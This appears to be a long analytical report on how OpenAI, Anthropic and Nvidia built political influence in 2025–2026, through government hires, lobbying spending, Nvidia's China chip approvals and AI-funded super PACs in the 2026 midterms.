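Two months before Driscoll's appointment, OpenAI added three people to work on state policy. Jessica Schumer, daughter of the Senate Democratic leader, took charge of policy and partnerships in the Northeast. She had been chief of staff at Barack Obama's Council of Economic Advisers and had led Amazon's public policy work in New York. Caulder Harvill-Childs, a Republican who had worked for the speaker of the Georgia House and then for Meta, got the same job for the Southeast. Thomas MacLellan, who had worked for cybersecurity companies and the National Governors Association, took over state cyber defense policy.

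Curi interpreted the appointments as a response to efforts by both parties to regulate AI. The assignments fit that interpretation, since OpenAI sent a Democrat to a mostly Democratic region and a Republican to a mostly Republican one, much as Meta later paired its infrastructure lobbyists. Schumer's assignment is regional, so her family name may matter less to the job than her experience in New York, one of the large states on which "reverse federalism" depends. Her father's position would still be valuable if Democrats took the Senate.

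Semafor reported that OpenAI's rivals were rushing to hire Democrats in the same period. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI hires Chuck Schumer’s daughter as lead government outreach during regulatory talks* likewise connected such hiring to the prospect of a Democratic House. OpenAI still went on to hire Lind and Driscoll. It had reason to hire both Democrats and people from the Trump administration, because a new Congress would change who wrote the laws but leave Trump in charge of the agencies until January 2029.

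### The administration's complaints against Anthropic

Anthropic had a harder relationship with the White House. It opposed the 2025 preemption clause that OpenAI supported, arguing that the country could not wait for Congress to regulate AI. In October 2025 Jack Clark, one of its founders, published an essay comparing AI to "a real and mysterious creature". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied that Anthropic was pursuing "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit the companies they govern.

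Sacks blamed Anthropic for what he called a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting startups. He also accused it of employing liberal staff to "lobby for the old Biden AI agenda", and of posing as a target of the administration while doing business with it. In July 2025 the Pentagon had given Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million, and in August the company had offered its products to all three branches of government for $1. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Sacks with a blog post listing the ways the company had cooperated with Trump.

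The complaint about liberal staff was only partly fair. Anthropic's first in-house lobbyist, Rachel Appleton, had worked in Biden's Justice Department, but her colleague Mary Croghan had been a senior Republican aide on the judiciary committee. In 2025 the company also formed a national security advisory council. According to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), the council's members include Roy Blunt, a former Republican senator, and David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA.

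Anthropic also hired outside firms with Republican contacts. By early 2026 it had paid nearly $1 million in total to two firms founded by Republicans, according to the Washington Examiner. One was Continental Strategy, whose founder, Carlos Trujillo, was an ambassador in Trump's first term. The total goes back to 2023, so some of the spending predates Trump's return. Anthropic was paying Democrats too. Tower 19 had received about $250,000, and Avenue Solutions, which advertises its relationships with Democratic members of Congress, had just registered to represent the company.

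### Chris Liddell

On February 13, 2026, Anthropic appointed Chris Liddell to its board. He had been deputy White House chief of staff for policy coordination in Trump's first term and had run the American Technology Council, which worked to modernize the government's technology. Before that, he was chief financial officer of Microsoft, General Motors and International Paper.

Anthropic may have put a former Trump official on its board because it wanted a friend of the administration. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term* (2026) led with his time in the White House. The appointment also partly answered Sacks's charge that the company was a refuge for Biden's people.

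Liddell's appointment can also be read as a financial hire. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026) described him as a seasoned finance executive who played a key role in taking General Motors public. Anthropic was moving toward its own stock market listing, which came nine months later, in November 2026.

Anthropic's announcement fits both explanations for Liddell's appointment. In it, Daniela Amodei, the company's president, praised his career "at the intersection of technology, public service, and governance". Anthropic could have found a finance executive with no White House experience, or a former Trump official who had never handled a share offering, so both parts of Liddell's record probably counted. The listing is the stronger explanation, because directors with his background ordinarily help companies prepare for one, and there is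 no comparable record of him dealing with the administration on Anthropic's behalf.

### The Pentagon dispute and what followed

Liddell's appointment came two weeks before Anthropic's break with the Pentagon. Hegseth wanted to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes", while Amodei wanted assurances that the military would not use them for mass surveillance of Americans or to control fully autonomous weapons. The relationship collapsed on Friday, February 27, and within hours Altman announced that OpenAI would take Anthropic's place, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Backlash Reveals New Pitfalls in Aligning With Trump* (2026). OpenAI had not yet hired Ball, Lind or Driscoll. It gained the work because it was willing to reach an agreement that Anthropic had refused, and then faced a public backlash.

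Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government had previously used only for foreign adversaries, and Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude. The Daily Beast reported that Anthropic filed two federal lawsuits in March, alleging unlawful retaliation. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 30 employees of the two companies, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

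By April the two sides were talking again, and Clark said publicly that Anthropic was sharing details of Mythos, its newest model, with officials. Bessent was worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was receptive to his concerns. That helped reopen communication with the company, according to Axios. The Daily Beast speculated that the hiring of Harrison Fields, a former Trump aide, might have played a part, but concern about Mythos is a better explanation because it gave officials a reason to talk to Anthropic regardless of who worked for it.

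Anthropic and the administration clashed again in June despite the thaw. After Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, took safety concerns about the company to Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to take Mythos and Fable offline.

Anthropic's lobbying spending grew during these disputes, from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios. OpenAI's rose from $560,000 to $1 million over the same period. The new subjects on Anthropic's 2026 report included defense procurement, supply chain risk and "acceptable use policy", the central issue in its argument with the Pentagon.

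About three-fifths of the increase in Anthropic's lobbying spending came before the designation, so that argument can't explain most of it. The company was already spending $1.1 million a quarter at the end of 2025. The earlier rise more likely came from the fight over state laws, Sacks's attacks and the company's own rapid growth. In the second quarter of 2026, when spending reached nearly $2 million, Anthropic's lobbyists reported meetings at the White House, the Treasury and the Commerce Department as well as in Congress.

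Liddell had been a director for seven months when an appeals court ruled in the dispute in September 2026. Sihao Huang left the White House science office for Anthropic that month, well after the designation and the June controls, when the company was already back in contact with the administration. Amodei also met Trump that autumn. If Amodei can speak to the president directly, he has less need for a former aide to carry messages, though he may still need someone who knows how the White House staff think about AI.

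### Where the two labs differ

Both labs recruited from the White House science office, where Ball and Huang had worked, and both also hired Democrats. OpenAI recruited more heavily from people leaving the second Trump administration, and created roles for its two best-known recruits. Anthropic gave its most prominent former Trump official a board seat, which carries a vote on how the company is run but no duty to lobby.

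Anthropic also relied more on outside firms, paying them $1.54 million in the first half of 2026, compared with OpenAI's $660,000, according to the Revolving Door Project. By then it had hired the Trump-connected Ballard Partners. A company in sudden trouble can hire such a firm much faster than it can recruit a senior official, and can end the contract when the trouble passes.

The administration treated the two companies differently more because of their policies than because of whom they hired. OpenAI supported preemption and accepted the Pentagon's work, while Anthropic opposed the 2025 preemption clause and refused to drop its limits on military use. Liddell's presence did not stop the designation, and OpenAI got its Pentagon work months before Ball, Lind and Driscoll arrived.

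Some hires from government are not political. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and in August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years, its head of corporate security. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for jobs that involve monitoring its own staff. Constantin, summarizing a Financial Times investigation, links these hires to the threat of foreign espionage. In a filing before its stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors that people were applying for jobs there under false identities.

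## Nvidia's ties to the White House, and the Republicans who run AI super PACs

Nvidia relied less on hired intermediaries than Meta, OpenAI or Anthropic did. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, personally made the case to Trump for selling chips in China. The industry's super PACs also operate outside company policy teams. Investors and companies supply the money, and political consultants from both parties decide how to spend it. Lobbying disclosures contain little information about either kind of influence.

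### Nvidia's lobbyists

Nvidia's federal lobbying spending grew almost eightfold in 2025, the year the administration blocked sales of one Nvidia chip to China, allowed them again, and then approved a better chip. Spending then leveled off. The second-quarter 2026 total reported by The Next Web was about the same as the company's quarterly average for 2025.

Nvidia's outside firms include Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck, which also represents the software company Palantir. Brownstein said its work for Nvidia involved issues "related to international trade in the semiconductor industry", Bloomberg Government found. That description is too broad to show which decisions the firm tried to influence.

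Nvidia also expanded its government relations staff, but none of its recruits has had as public a role as Joel Kaplan at Meta or Dan Driscoll at OpenAI. The central figure in its government relations is Tim Teter, who became general counsel in 2017. According to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang's 'pitbull' lawyer ran $10 million lobbying campaign* (2026), he oversees government affairs from headquarters in California, and executives who have worked with him and Huang describe the two as "like brothers".

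Teter helped run a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million to protect chip sales to China, CBS News reported in *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026). Part of his influence came through the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group whose board he has long served on. Sources told CBS that he spoke several times a day with officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The $10.5 million does not represent Nvidia's own spending. In *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*, Pritchard (2026) found that Nvidia's own team reported $4.97 million for 2025, and could not trace $3.7 million of the CBS total in the filings.

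Nvidia also formed a federal political action committee in August 2026, according to *Nvidia forms PAC to expand Washington lobbying* (Lee, 2026). Unlike a super PAC, a company's PAC may give money directly to candidates, but the law caps each gift, and the money must come from people such as employees and shareholders.

### Huang, Trump and the H20

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Nvidia designed the H20 to be weak enough to sell there legally. While Trump's team was considering a ban on H20 sales to China, Huang attended a donors' dinner at Mar-a-Lago, where he argued for allowing them, according to YAC News' *Trump approved Nvidia China chip sales after intelligence warning* (2026).

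Despite the dinner, the Commerce Department told Nvidia on April 9, 2025, that it needed a license to sell the H20 chip in China. Nvidia later took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. On April 14, the day before it disclosed the restriction, the company made the kind of promise Trump likes to announce, saying that it and its manufacturing partners would produce up to $500 billion of AI infrastructure in the United States over four years.

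Huang met Trump at the White House in July, and the administration reversed the restriction the same month. In August, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, objected that export controls "aren't bargaining chips". The restrictions exist to protect national security, and sharing the revenue does not reduce the danger the chips pose.

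### The H200

The H200 is more powerful than the H20 but a generation behind Nvidia's current Blackwell chips. On October 31, 2025, Huang told reporters that it was up to Trump whether Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips in China. Trump had just agreed to a trade truce with China's leader, Xi Jinping, and by November 21 his administration was considering sales of the H200, according to Novaknown's *Nvidia Paid $25M for Trump's Ballroom* (2026). On December 8, Trump approved H200 sales to vetted Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the revenue going to the U.S. government.

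Huang negotiated that share with Trump personally, whereas former officials working for Meta or OpenAI might get their company a hearing with the people who set such terms. Huang testified in December 2026 that Trump started at 50 percent, that he himself proposed 15, and that he accepted 25 when Trump decided on it (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*).

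The Commerce Department changed its licensing policy in January 2026 to let officials review applications one by one. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and the government collects the 25 percent from Nvidia as a tariff when they enter the United States on their way to China, as AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) explains. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so a charge on imports may be easier to defend in court.

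Congress gave Nvidia a second victory that December. Lawmakers dropped proposed limits on chip sales to China from the annual defense bill, Bloomberg Government reported. One proposal debated that autumn, the GAIN AI Act, would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones.

Nvidia got less business from the approval than Huang had hoped. In May 2025, he had valued the Chinese market at about $50 billion. The Commerce Department licensed nearly 580,000 H200s for Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, but Beijing restricted imports because it wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. By November 2026, about 600,000 of the chips were in storage in Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ended October 25 and then stopped shipping them.

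### What the access bought

Critics focus on Nvidia's $25 million gift for Trump's ballroom. Someone from the White House asked the company to contribute in October 2025, while its access to China was still undecided. Nvidia's board chose the highest of the suggested amounts, and the company asked for anonymity. Two months later, Trump approved H200 sales to China. Novaknown points out that the White House requested the money while it had the power to decide on the sales.

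Most of this comes from Huang's testimony to two House committees on December 1, 2026. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) announced the transcript's publication three days later. *Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang said he did not know who had made the request, but that it was not Trump. He also said there was "no relationship" between the gift and the approval. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, concluded that the administration had "put U.S. national security up for sale". Meeks also said Huang had described a request from Trump himself, but the transcript does not support this claim.

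Huang named Trump and Lutnick as his two main contacts in the administration, said he usually took the president's calls alone, and could not recall whether he had deleted messages from either man, so records of their private dealings may be incomplete. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority also complained, in *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), that he could not recall basic facts about sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China.

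The administration also had its own reasons to approve the sales. Huang argued that if China could buy older American chips, it would stay dependent on them and have less reason to develop its own. He largely persuaded Trump and Lutnick, according to *Scoop* (Caputo and Curi, 2026). The sales also suited the truce with Xi and were expected to bring in revenue. China later limited H200 imports, which gives the dependence argument some support because Beijing evidently saw dependence as a danger. But the limits also suggest that the policy could not keep China dependent.

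YAC News found documents for the payments, meetings and approvals, but none showing that one was exchanged for another. Trump lifted the H20 restriction about three months before Nvidia made its gift, so Huang had already changed the president's mind once without it. The gift may have helped with the H200, but Huang's access and his argument are better documented causes.

Trump's accounts also bought up to $1 million of Nvidia shares on January 6, 2026, a week before the H200 rule came out. His representatives said that independent managers had made the purchases and had sole authority over trading.

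### Huang's resignation and return

In November 2026, Huang resigned after admitting to affairs, including one with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspected of spying for China. He returned as chief executive eleven days later, after Trump intervened with Nvidia's board and assured it that reinstating him would not threaten national security. The Justice Department had nothing to show that Huang or Nvidia had done anything wrong, one of its officials told Newsweek.

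This was an extraordinary favor, but it left Nvidia more dependent on Trump. Within days he told the New York Post that he had thought about having the government take a stake in the company.

The scandal also brought tighter controls. Trump had approved action against suspected diversion of Nvidia chips in May, August and November 2026, but Lutnick kept stalling, according to Caputo and Curi's sources. Lutnick reportedly warned of a trade war with China. A Commerce spokesperson denied that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had confronted Lutnick and would not immediately comment on the other allegations. The Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed on November 23, as Revell reported in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (2026). A week earlier, it had announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in data centers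 in Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries.

Congress was also reconsidering the limits it had dropped in 2025. By late November, the bipartisan AI Overwatch Act, Chip Security Act and MATCH Act were on course to be added to the year-end defense bill, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). OpenAI was among the supporters. Huang's relationship with Trump did not stop the bills from advancing or Nvidia's customers from allying with its critics.

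### Who runs the super PACs

Three networks provided much of the AI industry's election money. Each employs both Republicans and Democrats and has separate committees to support each party's candidates.

| Network | Main funders | Republican leadership | Democratic leadership | Republican committee | Democratic committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Zac Moffatt | Josh Vlasto | American Mission | Think Big |
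| Meta's committees | Meta | Brian Baker | Hilltop Public Solutions | Forge the Future Project | Making Our Tomorrow |
| Public First | Anthropic, among others | Chris Stewart | Brad Carson | Defending Our Values PAC | Jobs and Democracy PAC |

Leading the Future, which supports light regulation and federal preemption, began in August 2025 with around $100 million. Andreessen and Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave as individuals.

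Moffatt founded the Republican consulting firm Targeted Victory and ran digital strategy for Mitt Romney's 2012 presidential campaign. Vlasto worked for two New York Democrats, Senator Chuck Schumer and Governor Andrew Cuomo, and later for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Fairshake showed in 2024 that an industry could spend heavily in both parties' primaries with ads about other subjects. The AI network's separate committees make it easier to support both parties, because a Republican voter who sees an ad from American Mission may never learn that the same network is helping Democrats.

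NBC News reported in autumn 2025 that Trump's aides objected to Leading the Future's willingness to help Democrats and to Vlasto's history with Schumer, and that they warned donors about angering the president. Trump and Leading the Future both wanted preemption, so the dispute was about loyalty. Moffatt's Republican record evidently did not win the aides over. Andreessen Horowitz also had access to Trump through Bruce Mehlman, one of its outside lobbyists, who joined a White House meeting with the president and Lutnick on December 10, 2025.

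Meta set up its own committees and committed $65 million, aimed mainly at state elections, because states were writing most of the AI laws it opposed. Baker, a longtime Republican consultant, runs the American Technology Excellence Project with Hilltop, a Democratic firm. Meta later took back some of the money, leaving at most $40 million for the campaign.

Public First supports stronger safeguards and opposes a policy Trump favored. Stewart is a former Republican congressman from Utah who served on the House Intelligence Committee, and Carson is a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma. Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, on February 12, 2026, the day before appointing Chris Liddell, an official in Trump's first administration, to its own board.

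The Republican side of Public First seeks out conservatives who distrust technology companies or want to keep chips out of China. Its early ads supported Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who had fought the 2025 preemption clause, and Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. In November 2026 Ricketts proposed a bill that would have forced the Commerce Department to decide within 30 days whether to blacklist Megaspeed. He already criticized China before the ads ran, so they probably rewarded his position more than they shaped it.

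### Alex Bores's defeat

The networks spent more on the Democratic primary in New York's 12th Congressional District, in Manhattan, than on any other race. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a member of the New York State Assembly who had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law that requires developers of the most advanced AI models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Leading the Future made him its first public target.

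It spent more than $8.1 million against him. Some of the ads attacked his earlier job at Palantir over the company's work for immigration enforcement, an issue more likely than AI safety to sway Democratic voters in Manhattan. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Together the two networks spent more than $23 million on one House primary, nearly 30 percent of the $79 million that AI super PACs spent on all House and Senate races that cycle.

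Bores finished second in June 2026. His defeat might discourage other state legislators from writing AI laws, which was presumably one of Leading the Future's aims. The ads may not have caused his defeat, though. Public First outspent Leading the Future almost two to one, and the winner, Micah Lasher, was a strong local candidate who had once worked for the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so Bores's defeat did not give Leading the Future a representative who shared its position.

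### The midterm results

AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats, according to a count by Molly White's Tech Influence Watch that Stan cites. Meta's spending on state races would be additional. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, where its money was unlikely to change the result.

Two super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. It was the network's largest expenditure on a competitive race, but she lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". In the closest races, most of the Republicans backed by either side of the AI fight lost, according to Fortune's tally. Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, although the Republicans it backed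 had also fared badly.

The groups did much better in primaries. Technology super PACs spent money in the primaries for 88 seats on the November ballot and got the result they wanted in 80, according to White's *Election results*. That count includes cryptocurrency groups, and a committee can improve its record by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. The tally of close general elections has the opposite bias, because it leaves out the safe seats where Leading the Future spent most of its money.

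Republicans did poorly for reasons that had little to do with AI. *Takeaways from the 2026 midterm elections* (Zimmermann, 2026) describes the results as an apparent rejection of Trump's agenda, which the Iran war and rising costs had undermined. Voters were also hostile to the AI industry, rejecting AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures that day. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million. It will need Democratic votes in the new Congress to pass preemption, so Vlasto's side of the network is more valuable than it was in 2025.
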